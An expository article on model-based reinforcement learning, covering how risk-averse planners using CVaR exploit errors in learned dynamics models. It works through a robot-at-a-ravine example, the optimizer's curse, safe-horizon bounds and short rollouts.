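# Risk-averse planning with learned dynamics models, and how it exploits model errors

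## Planning with a learned model of the environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the program also learns to predict the effects of its actions, so it can compare courses of action before trying any of them. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides the work into learning the model and then combining it with planning. The idea predates the neural networks now used for it. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) described Dyna, a class of programs that alternated between acting in the world and working with a learned model of it. It showed one of these programs finding routes in a navigation task.

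A planner of this kind normally looks for the actions with the best average result. A *risk-averse* planner gives extra weight to the worst results. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives a medical example: an aggressive treatment may work best for most patients but harm a minority, and a patient may reasonably prefer a milder one that works slightly less well for most people. Applying this preference to a learned model causes a problem, because the worst predicted results often occur in situations that the data barely cover.

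### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot must get to the far side of a ravine. It can cross a narrow bridge, which takes 10 seconds, or follow a wide path around the end of the ravine, which takes 40 seconds and has no drop beside it. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. The *state* $s$ is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, here the robot's position, heading and speed, the wind, and the condition of the planks. An *action* $a$ is a command, such as a wheel speed and a steering angle. The *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward* $R(s, a)$ is a number that the robot receives at each step, here −1 for every second that passes and 100 on arrival. The *return* is the sum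 of the rewards over a whole attempt, so crossing the bridge without falling gives a return of 90 and taking the path gives 60. A fall ends the attempt with a return of −100.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. The standard aim is the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive late. The bridge example sets it to 1.

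Many systems also record harm in a separate number called a *safety cost*, for example 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The designer can then cap the number of falls instead of choosing a penalty for each one. Including the penalty in the reward is simpler, but Rigter points out that large penalties make an already difficult reward harder to design and can obscure what the algorithm is optimising for.

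A real robot never observes the whole state, so *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *world model* in two parts. One part compresses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. The other predicts, for a given action, the next internal state and observation, the reward, the safety cost and whether the attempt ends. The compression can lose information needed for safety, because two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe. For example, a crack in a plank doesn't affect how fast the robot crosses until the plank breaks.

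### Fitting a dynamics model and rolling it forward

A *dynamics model* (the term includes world models) is trained on a record of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, and the state that followed. The robot may collect the transitions itself as it learns, or an engineer may supply a fixed dataset and allow no further trials, a setting called *offline reinforcement learning*.

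The simplest dynamics model is a neural network that outputs a single predicted next state. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until the predictions sit close to the recorded next states. A *probabilistic* network outputs a distribution instead. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta$, both of which depend on the state and action, and minimise

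$$\sum_{n} \left[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n) - s_{n+1}\right]^\top \Sigma_\theta^{-1}(s_n,a_n) \left[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n) - s_{n+1}\right] + \log\det \Sigma_\theta(s_n,a_n)$$

The left-hand term penalizes errors in predicting the recorded next state, but penalizes them less where the network predicted a wide spread. The logarithm penalizes wide spreads, so predicting one everywhere doesn't reduce the loss.

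To simulate a crossing, the planner feeds the current state and an action into the model and draws the next state from the predicted distribution. It then feeds that state back in with the next action, and repeats this to produce a *rollout*. With steps of a tenth of a second, ten seconds on the bridge take 100 applications of the model. Every application after the first takes a prediction as input instead of a measurement, so small errors add up. A model that misjudges the robot's sideways drift by one centimetre per second is 10 centimetres out at the end of the bridge and 40 centimetres out at the end of the path. The error on the path is harmless because the path is wide, but the bridge is so narrow that 10 centimetres may decide whether the simulated robot falls.

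One remedy is to train the model on its own predictions, as is done with the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for walking robots. According to *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), the model trains on 8-step rollouts, then generates 100 simulated steps for each update of the walking policy, or two seconds of motion at the robot's control rate. The rollouts used to train the policy are therefore still about twelve times longer than those used to train the model.

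### Two ways to use the model

In *decision-time planning* the robot consults the model while it acts. Chua and colleagues built a widely cited example, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). For the robot at the ravine its loop would run as follows:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Draw many candidate action sequences at random, some of which lead onto the bridge and some onto the path.
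3. Simulate each sequence several times in the model (PETS uses 20 simulated copies of the robot, or *particles*) and average the predicted returns.
4. Draw new candidates close to the ones that scored best, and score those. This refinement is the *cross-entropy method*.
5. Execute only the first action of the best sequence, then go back to step 1.

In *model predictive control*, the planner executes only the first action of each plan, then takes a new measurement and replans, so it doesn't have to rely on a long chain of predictions. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes sampling methods of this sort as still the main methods for searching over high-dimensional actions.

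*Background planning* uses the model to train a policy before the agent has to act. The policy acts inside the model, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves it on the resulting rollouts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from decision-time planning by when the agent uses the model, which is either to improve its behaviour while it interacts with the environment or to improve itself when it is not interacting.

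Decision-time planning is much slower than background planning, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, because it repeats the search at every step. But engineers can train the model on data without rewards and choose the reward later, so the ravine robot could switch from optimising speed to optimising battery life without retraining. A policy from background planning reacts quickly and may never query the model again once it runs on the robot. It can still reflect the model's errors, as Wang and colleagues observe, because it learned from simulated experience.

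Learning a model can greatly reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. On the simulated running task half-cheetah, Chua and colleagues matched the final performance of two leading algorithms that learn without a model, Soft Actor-Critic and Proximal Policy Optimization, with 8 and 125 times fewer samples, respectively. Needing fewer samples is the main attraction of learned models for robots, because robots can break while collecting them.

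### Where learned world models are in use

Both decision-time and background planning have been used on physical robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports decision-time planning on Franka robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the model's robot training data. Given a visual goal, the arms reached, grasped, and picked and placed objects. The system waited for each action to finish before sending the next. *Robotic World Model* (2025) uses background planning. Its walking policies trained inside the learned simulator, then ran on a four-legged ANYmal D and a humanoid Unitree G1 without further training on the hardware. Its successor, RWM-U, learns from recorded data alone and uses an uncertainty estimate to keep the policy away from states the model does not cover.

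Driving companies use world models mostly to test a driving system, which Wang and colleagues treat as a third mode of use. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces matching camera and lidar data. It can generate events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, which Waymo calls "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality". Waymo's fleet never recorded some of these situations, so the simulator draws on general video for them. Waymo shows many such scenes but publishes no measure of their accuracy, which would be hard to produce without recordings of real events for comparison.

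The most visible learned environment models generate game-like worlds. On 27 October, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced *Genie 4*, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds with sound in real time. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3, and that researchers have used the model experimentally to rehearse robot tasks. DeepMind acknowledges that visual details can still drift and objects can fail to persist, especially in longer sessions. These errors are a minor flaw for a player, but if an obstacle disappears from the model, a planner will treat the path as clear.

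### Two kinds of uncertainty

Gusts of wind will push the robot to slightly different places on identical attempts. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, randomness in the environment itself, which no amount of data can remove. The designers may also not know how slippery the planks are. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which a few dozen trips across the bridge would resolve.

A probabilistic network captures the randomness of the wind, because it learns its predicted variance from the spread of the recorded outcomes, but it does not capture uncertainty due to missing data. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data. On planks the robot has never touched, the network may predict a tiny variance or an enormous one, because training did not constrain it there.

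The common remedy is an *ensemble*. PETS draws five datasets from the recorded transitions by sampling with replacement, and trains one probabilistic network on each. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so this *ensemble disagreement* serves as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose 20% of rollouts on the bridge end in a fall. If each of the five networks gives a 20% chance of a fall, they agree on how dangerous the bridge is. If one network predicts a certain fall and the other four predict none, the same 20% reflects ignorance about the bridge. PETS can separate the two cases when each particle stays with one network for the whole rollout. The variance among a network's particles, averaged over the networks, measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the networks' averages measures epistemic uncertainty.

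On four simulated control tasks, Chua and colleagues found that the probabilistic ensemble performed best overall, followed by a single probabilistic network, an ensemble of single-prediction networks and, last, one single-prediction network. The comparison measured reward on ordinary tasks, so it is good evidence that ensembles help a planner learn quickly but little evidence of whether they detect rare dangers.

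### Weighting the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Rigter states it for costs, where the bad outcomes are the high ones; for returns they are the low ones. With $N$ simulated returns sorted from worst to best, $G_{(1)} \le \dots \le G_{(N)}$, and $k = \alpha N$ a whole number,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)}$$

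In this example, the model produces ten rollouts for each route. On the bridge, nine rollouts cross safely and return 90, while one falls and returns −100. On the path, all ten return 60.

| Level α | Outcomes in the average | Bridge | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | all ten | 71 | 60 |
| 0.7 | worst seven | 62.9 | 60 |
| 0.6 | worst six | 58.3 | 60 |
| 0.2 | worst two | −5 | 60 |
| 0.1 | worst one | −100 | 60 |

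At level 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and the planner takes the bridge. It switches to the path at a level between 0.7 and 0.6, and below that level the fall dominates the score.

Rigter explains that CVaR has become the usual measure of risk because it avoids the faults of two alternatives. *Value at risk* is only a quantile, so it ignores how bad the returns below that quantile are. In the bridge example, the second-worst of ten returns is 90 whether the penalty for falling is 100 or a million. A penalty on variance can lower a plan's score even when every outcome improves, if the improvement also spreads the outcomes out.

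In a problem with many steps, the designer must also choose between *static* and *dynamic* CVaR. Static CVaR is computed on the return of the whole attempt, as in the table. Dynamic CVaR is applied again at every step, which amounts to assuming bad luck each time. Rigter's example has two steps, each with two equally likely transitions. The worst half of the runs have costs of 2 and 4, so the static CVaR at level 0.5 is their average, 3. The dynamic CVaR is 4, the cost when the bad transition happens at both steps. Dynamic CVaR is easier to optimise because the best action depends only on the current state, but its pessimism compounds with every step.

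### The problem

The model generates all ten bridge outcomes, and the planner's choice depends on the one fall. The data are likely to lack falls, since nobody deliberately drives a robot off a bridge to collect them. If the recorded trips all kept to the middle of the planks, the simulated fall may be a network's bad guess about the edge. Such a fall is a *fictitious disaster*, and a planner at level 0.2 gives up 30 points on every trip to avoid it. The opposite error is *fictitious safety*. If the real bridge has a slippery stretch that no recorded trip touched, the model may return 90 ten times out of ten. CVaR is then 90 at every level, so risk aversion gives no protection. Changing the single fall to a crossing raises the mean by 19 points and the CVaR at level 0.2 by 95, so an objective that weights the tail is most sensitive to predictions in the states with the least data. New experience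 corrects the two errors unequally. A robot that wrongly expects a safe crossing will discover the error by falling, while one that wrongly expects a fall stays off the bridge and never collects the data that would change the prediction. In offline reinforcement learning, neither error is corrected before deployment. The search also does not sample the model's errors evenly. It keeps whatever scores well, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them, which is called *model exploitation*.

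## How optimization finds the errors in a learned model

A planner that compares many simulated plans tends to choose one that the model overestimates, even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ravine robot has several plans that would all really return 60. The model's estimate for each plan is 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. If the planner simulates one plan, the estimate is right on average. If it simulates two and picks the one with the higher estimate, that estimate is 50 a quarter of the time, when both are too low, and 70 otherwise, for an average of 65. With ten plans the average is just under 70, though the real return is still 60.

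### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions, gave this effect its name. It calculates the effect for options of equal true value whose estimates have normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment (the chosen option's estimate minus its true value) is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

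The general proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is really best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The first step holds because $i'$ has the highest true value, and the second because $i^*$ has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

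The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The 2006 paper printed 0.22 for the first case. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) attributes this to a simulation error and reports that disappointment fades more slowly than they had thought.) Errors that the options share also do less damage, because they shift all the estimates together. For example, two plans that cross the same planks share the model's errors about those planks.

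In the example so far, all the plans were equally good, so the planner overestimated its return but did not lose any. It loses return when the model is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose the model has plenty of data on the wide path and correctly predicts a return of 60. Ten different ways of crossing the bridge all return 50, but the model overestimates or underestimates each by 20, independently and with equal probability. The chance that at least one bridge plan scores 70 is then 1,023 in 1,024, so the planner almost always takes the bridge, expecting 70 and getting 50. The search favours plans with the least reliable estimates, which are those that pass through states with little data. Simulating each plan with more particles does not help, because it averages out the simulated wind but not the model's error. The cross-entropy method can worsen the problem because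 it draws its next candidates close to the plan that scored 70.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior estimate, giving noisy estimates less weight. Ben-Haim reports their proof that this removes the optimizer's curse, then asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. This is hard to answer for a learned model, because the designer would have to know how wrong the model is in places where there is nothing to check it against.

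### Early demonstrations

Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, gives an early example of this problem in learned models. He simulated a cart that must reach a target position quickly while balancing a pole. Dropping the pole ended the trial and added a million to the cost. He started with a simple linear controller, which could bring the cart to the target from 10 units away, and used it to record 50 data points near the target. He then fitted a non-linear model to these points and computed the best policy on the assumption that the model was correct. That policy succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from further out. Schneider explains that it crashed because the best path according to the model strayed far from the pole angles and angular velocities in the data.

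He then kept the 50 points and changed the planning. The new planner used the model's whole predicted distribution, which widens where data are scarce, and penalized any probability that fell outside the permitted states. This controller returned the cart from 17 units away and never let the pole tilt more than 0.13 radians, about 7 degrees. Its cost was 12,393, which fell to 6,270 after two rounds of adding new data and replanning, and the pole never fell. The experiment covers one simulated system and one starting distance, but both planners worked from the same data, so the difference came from how they treated the model's uncertainty.

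The best-known demonstration comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the player's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside this network. In early experiments, it learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts and made fireballs vanish as they formed in others, neither of which is possible in the real game. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which a player cannot see, and this gave it more ways to manipulate the network.

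Ha and Schmidhuber's countermeasure was a *temperature* setting, which controls how much randomness the network adds to its predictions. They trained a controller at each setting and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
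| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers that looked almost perfect in the model were no better than chance. Part of the gap in the first row arises without any search for the model's errors. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters fail to shoot whatever the player does, so any policy looks safe. By contrast, the controller had to find the movements that made fireballs vanish. More randomness made such tricks harder to rely on, but too much made the simulated game too hard to learn from. The results that favour a temperature of 1.15 come from testing in the real game, which offline reinforcement learning does not allow before deployment.

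The phrase "model exploitation" became common after this paper and a 2019 one on short rollouts, discussed below. Earlier writers used the terms "model bias" and "compounding error". Schneider's title contains "exploiting", but in the sense of making good use of uncertainty estimates.

### When a model reverses the ranking of two policies

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), Bhamidipaty and colleagues define exploitation without reference to any search method. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ when the transition function is $T$, and let $\hat T$ be the learned version. The two are *exploitable*, relative to a set of policies and a given task, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

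$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

The model ranks the two policies in the wrong order. In the ravine example, the model predicted a fall in 10% of crossings, which gives the bridge an average of 71 against 60 for the path. If the real rate is 20%, the bridge averages 52 and the path is better. If the real rate is 5%, the model is still wrong, but the bridge is better either way, so the error doesn't change the choice.

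A coarse model might give two policies the same score when one is really better. This error is fairly harmless because it does not reverse their order. The paper's main theorem shows that a model cannot have only errors of this kind if the set of policies is rich enough. A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state, and the set is rich enough if it contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in those probabilities. On any such set, two transition models that do not rank all the policies identically must put at least one pair in opposite orders, as long as neither model scores every policy the same.

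The proof compares the directions in which the two models' expected returns rise fastest as the policy's action probabilities change. If the directions differ at some policy, a small adjustment raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, so policies on either side of that point form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the open set, they agree over the whole space, because expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the probabilities. The two models then rank every policy identically, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

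The result still holds when the planner is restricted to sensible policies, such as the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return, or policies that choose actions almost deterministically.

The open-set argument does not apply to a planner that chooses from a fixed, finite list of policies, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues find no general guarantee there either. In *reward hacking*, a stand-in reward function ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true one. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for nearly any finite list of policies, some stand-in reward gives a different ranking from the true reward without reversing any pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the equivalent claim for transition models fails, using a task with two states and two actions. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and a third earns 1 in one state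 and 0 in the other. Every possible transition model ranks these policies in the same order, so no model can give a different ranking, even a harmless one.

This counterexample rules out a guarantee that covers every task, but a planner choosing among those three policies can't go wrong. For a particular list of policies, the model ranks them correctly if their true values are all further apart than twice its largest error in value. However, a planner that samples and refines action sequences does not work from a fixed list, and a longer search is likely to find plans whose values are closer together.

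The theorem does not imply that planners will fail. Its proof constructs a reversed pair of policies on either side of a single point, and they can be arbitrarily close together, so their returns may differ very little. Among policies within 0.01 of the best real return, a reversal can lower the real return by at most 0.01. The theorem also shows only that a reversed pair exists, and a planner may never choose between those two policies. The optimizer's curse better predicts what a search will pick.

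### How far ahead a planner can look

To separate trivial reversals from serious ones, Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. This version does allow a guarantee, which depends on the model's error $\delta$, the largest *total variation distance* between the real and predicted next-state distributions over all states and actions. A $\delta$ of 0.01 means that the model misplaces at most one percentage point of probability for any state and action.

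The guarantee rests on the *simulation lemma*, a standard result that limits how far a policy's expected return can differ between two transition models. The planning horizon enters as the *effective horizon* $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tightest form of the lemma gives

$$|J_{T}(\pi) - J_{\hat T}(\pi)| \;\le\; h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

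If this limit is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the models cannot disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions at once. Solving for $h$ gives the *safe horizon*:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\right]$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is $\sqrt{400} = 20$ and the safe horizon is $(2+20)/2 = 11$ steps. The maximum return at that horizon is also 11, so the guarantee rules out reversals larger than about 9% of the maximum return. At an effective horizon of 100, the same 1% error allows a reversal of almost 50 points out of 100.

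The paper proves that the formula cannot be improved, using an example that can be set at the ravine. Suppose there are two bridges, and each gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the robot stays up. One is sound, and the other gives way with probability 0.01 at each step, but the model has them the wrong way round. At an effective horizon of 11, the sound bridge has an expected return of 11 and the weak one 10, so a planner that trusts the model picks the weak bridge and loses exactly 1 point. But a robot that spends 100 steps on the weak bridge has a 63% chance of falling, while on the sound one it never falls. The guarantee covers expected return and does not limit the probability of a disaster, so a planner that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes needs a separate argument.

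Large penalties weaken the guarantee further because the tolerance scales with the range of the rewards. The ravine robot's rewards run from about −100 for a fall to 100 for arrival, so $\varepsilon = 1$ corresponds to 200 points, more than the difference between crossing and falling. The safe crossing and the path differ by 30 points, so the designer must set $\varepsilon$ to 0.15 to rule out reversals larger than that. The safe horizon then drops to about 4.5 steps, less than half a second of a ten-second crossing.

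Nobody can compute the horizon for a learned model in practice, because $\delta$ is the error at the worst state and action, for which there may be no data. The error also predicts harm only crudely. In two of the paper's three-state examples, a model with an error of 0.81 produced reversals of at most 0.66, while a model with an error of 0.64 produced one of 4.35. The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous states, which most robots have, to future work.

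### Compounding error and short rollouts

The safe horizon shrinks as the model gets worse because errors accumulate along a rollout. Suppose each prediction is off by at most $e$, and the environment multiplies any existing difference between two states by at most $L$ per step. After $H$ steps the simulated state is off by at most

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

The robot on the bridge had an error of 0.1 centimetres per step. If $L = 1$, the limit after 100 steps is 10 centimetres, as in the earlier example. If the steering corrects deviations, so that $L = 0.9$, the limit never exceeds 1 centimetre. If deviations grow by 5% per step ($L = 1.05$), as they might for a robot that is tipping over, the limit after 100 steps is 2.6 metres. These limits are too low for a rollout that drifts away from the data, because the formula holds $e$ fixed while each single prediction gets worse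 in the states the rollout enters.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proposed what became the standard remedy. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), starts each simulation from a state that the agent really visited and runs it for only a few steps. For the bridge this means starting from many recorded positions along the planks and simulating half a second from each, so the drift stays within half a centimetre. The loop runs as follows:

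1. Train an ensemble of probabilistic networks on the real transitions.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy and store the new transitions.
3. Pick stored states at random, and from each one simulate $k$ steps with the current policy, using a randomly chosen network at every step.
4. Improve the policy on the simulated transitions with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, then repeat.

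Janner and colleagues first tried to justify the method with theory, but their analysis did not support it. For full-length rollouts, their upper bound on the gap between simulated and real return grows with the square of the effective horizon. For branched rollouts, the bound depends on the model error $\epsilon_m$ and on $\epsilon_\pi$, which measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Each additional simulated step lowers the bound by at most $\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises it by $(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. The increase is always larger, so according to this bound the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model.

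The pessimism comes from assuming that the model gets worse as fast as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured the error and found that it grew more slowly, especially for models trained on more data. If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model error under the current policy and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the policy shift, extending a rollout beyond $k$ steps is worthwhile as long as $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy shift of 0.1 and a model error of 0.08, the best length is 23 steps, and with a model error above 0.1 it is again zero. They report that MBPO learned faster than earlier model-based methods, matched the final performance of the best model-free ones, and worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed.

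Short rollouts have a cost of their own. A five-step simulation cannot show whether the robot reaches the far side, so the learning algorithm adds a *value estimate*, a learned prediction of all the reward still to come:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H \hat Q(\hat s_{t+H}, \hat a_{t+H})$$

Optimization can exploit errors in $\hat Q$ just as it exploits errors in the model. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 100-point overestimate in $\hat Q$ adds 95 points to the total if the rollout ends after 5 steps, and 13 if it ends after 200. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) argues for long rollouts in the offline setting on this basis. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, applies no uncertainty penalty. It stops a rollout when ensemble disagreement crosses a threshold, and it routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps. Across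 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods and set new best results on seven. Versions restricted to short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated values.

This shows that no single rollout length is always safe, since shortening the rollout means relying less on the dynamics model and more on the value estimate. It does not refute Janner and colleagues, whose agent keeps collecting real data that can correct an inflated value estimate. The type of model also matters. In experiments described in *Reinforcement Learning*, models that predict one step at a time mostly gave their best results with rollouts of one or two steps, while a diffusion model that predicts a whole sequence at once still performed well at 31 steps. Training the diffusion model on sequences of 32 steps instead of 8 helped only marginally, however. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning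 via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares three world models for robot manipulation whose predictions look similar early in a rollout. On all three long tasks shown, one model's predictions start to deviate substantially at step 50 and are severely corrupted by step 100.

Replanning after every action further protects a decision-time planner. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares such a planner's predicted and actual returns on a simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and finds only small differences. It suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning are likely reasons. The comparison covers thirty test episodes, ten from each of three training runs, so it would probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand episodes.

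## What weighting the worst outcomes does to model errors

The safe-horizon guarantee limits errors in a plan's expected return. A risk-averse planner ranks plans by CVaR instead, and the same model error can shift that ranking much further. In the bridge example, turning the one simulated fall into a safe crossing raised the CVaR at level 0.2 by 1/0.2 = 5 times as much as the mean.

### How the error grows by 1/α

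Let $Z$ be the real return of a plan over a whole attempt and $\hat Z$ the return in the model, and suppose both lie in a range of width $R$. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between their distributions. (In the safe-horizon formula, δ measured the error of a single predicted step. Here it covers the return of the whole attempt.) The mean changes most if the model moves a share $\delta$ of the probability from one end of the range to the other, so

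$$|\mathbb{E}[Z] - \mathbb{E}[\hat Z]| \le R\delta$$

For CVaR, it helps to start from an equivalent definition that optimizers often use:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{b}\left\{\, b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-Z)^+\big] \right\}$$

Here $(x)^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The threshold $b$ is a candidate for the return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. The bound then takes three steps:

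1. Fix any $b$ within the range. The shortfall lies between 0 and $R$, so its average under the model differs from its real average by at most $R\delta$.
2. The definition divides the average shortfall by α, so the expression in braces differs by at most $R\delta/\alpha$.
3. This holds for every $b$, so the two maxima also differ by at most that much.

$$|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat Z)| \le \frac{R\delta}{\alpha}$$

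Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a version for sequences of steps, which replaces δ with the one-step errors, averaged over the states the policy visits and added up over the attempt. They also give an example that reaches the limit, in which the return is 0 with probability $p \le \alpha$ and 1 otherwise. Its CVaR is $1 - p/\alpha$, so lowering $p$ by ε raises the CVaR by exactly ε/α.

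For the ravine robot, returns on the bridge run from −100 to 90, so $R$ is 190. The path scores about 30 points above or below the bridge. To be sure that the modelled CVaR at level 0.1 is within 30 points of the real one, the designer needs a total error of at most 0.016 over the crossing, or about 1.6 chances in 10,000 per step over 100 steps. For the mean, the allowed error is ten times as large. Adding up the errors of the steps somewhat overstates the total on long attempts, because a run can go wrong for the first time only once. For the mean, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) removes this overstatement with a tight bound of the kind used for the safe horizon.

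The CVaR bound becomes useless once δ reaches α, because $R\delta/\alpha$ is then the whole range. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, derive a sharper limit with the same breaking point. They state it for costs. For returns, with $z_{\min}$ the worst possible return and δ smaller than α, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \;\ge\; \frac{\delta}{\alpha}\, z_{\min} + \left(1-\frac{\delta}{\alpha}\right)\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha-\delta}(\hat Z)$$

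The worst possible return gets a weight of δ/α, where δ is the probability the model misplaces and α is the fraction of outcomes counted as worst. If both are 0.1, the model could have left out every outcome in the real worst tenth.

If the model gets every return wrong by at most 2 points, the CVaR is also wrong by at most 2 points at any level, so focusing on the worst outcomes doesn't amplify the error. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026), a paper on stock-ordering decisions, proves that the error in CVaR at level α is at most 1/α times the average size of the error in the return. An average error of 2 points can therefore shift the CVaR at level 0.1 by 20 points, but only if all of the error falls among the worst tenth of outcomes. Such errors are plausible for a learned model because disasters are the outcomes most often missing from its data.

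### Three plans

This example, with invented numbers and α = 0.1, includes both fictitious disaster and fictitious safety. Plan A returns 6 every time, in reality and in the model. Plan B is the fictitious disaster, since it really returns 10 every time but the model predicts a 2% chance of −100. Plan C is the fictitious safety, since it really has a 2% chance of −100 and otherwise returns 12, but the model predicts 12 every time.

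A disaster with a 2% probability makes up a fifth of the worst 10% of outcomes, so the modelled CVaR of plan B is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12, and the real CVaR of plan C is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 12 = −10.4.

| Plan | Real mean | Modelled mean | Real CVaR | Modelled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 7.8 | 10 | −12 |
| C | 9.76 | 12 | −10.4 | 12 |

The errors in the table are as large as the bounds allow. For plan B, $R$ is 110 and δ is 0.02, so the mean can be wrong by at most 2.2 and the CVaR by at most 22.

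If only A and B are available, a planner that maximizes the mean correctly takes B. The CVaR planner takes A, giving up 4 points on every attempt to avoid a disaster that exists only in the model. Once C is available, both planners take it. C's real mean is only 0.24 below that of B, but its real CVaR is the worst of the three plans, 20.4 points below the best. The model ranks the plans in exactly the reverse order of their real CVaR, whereas its ranking by mean only swaps B and C, whose real means are nearly equal.

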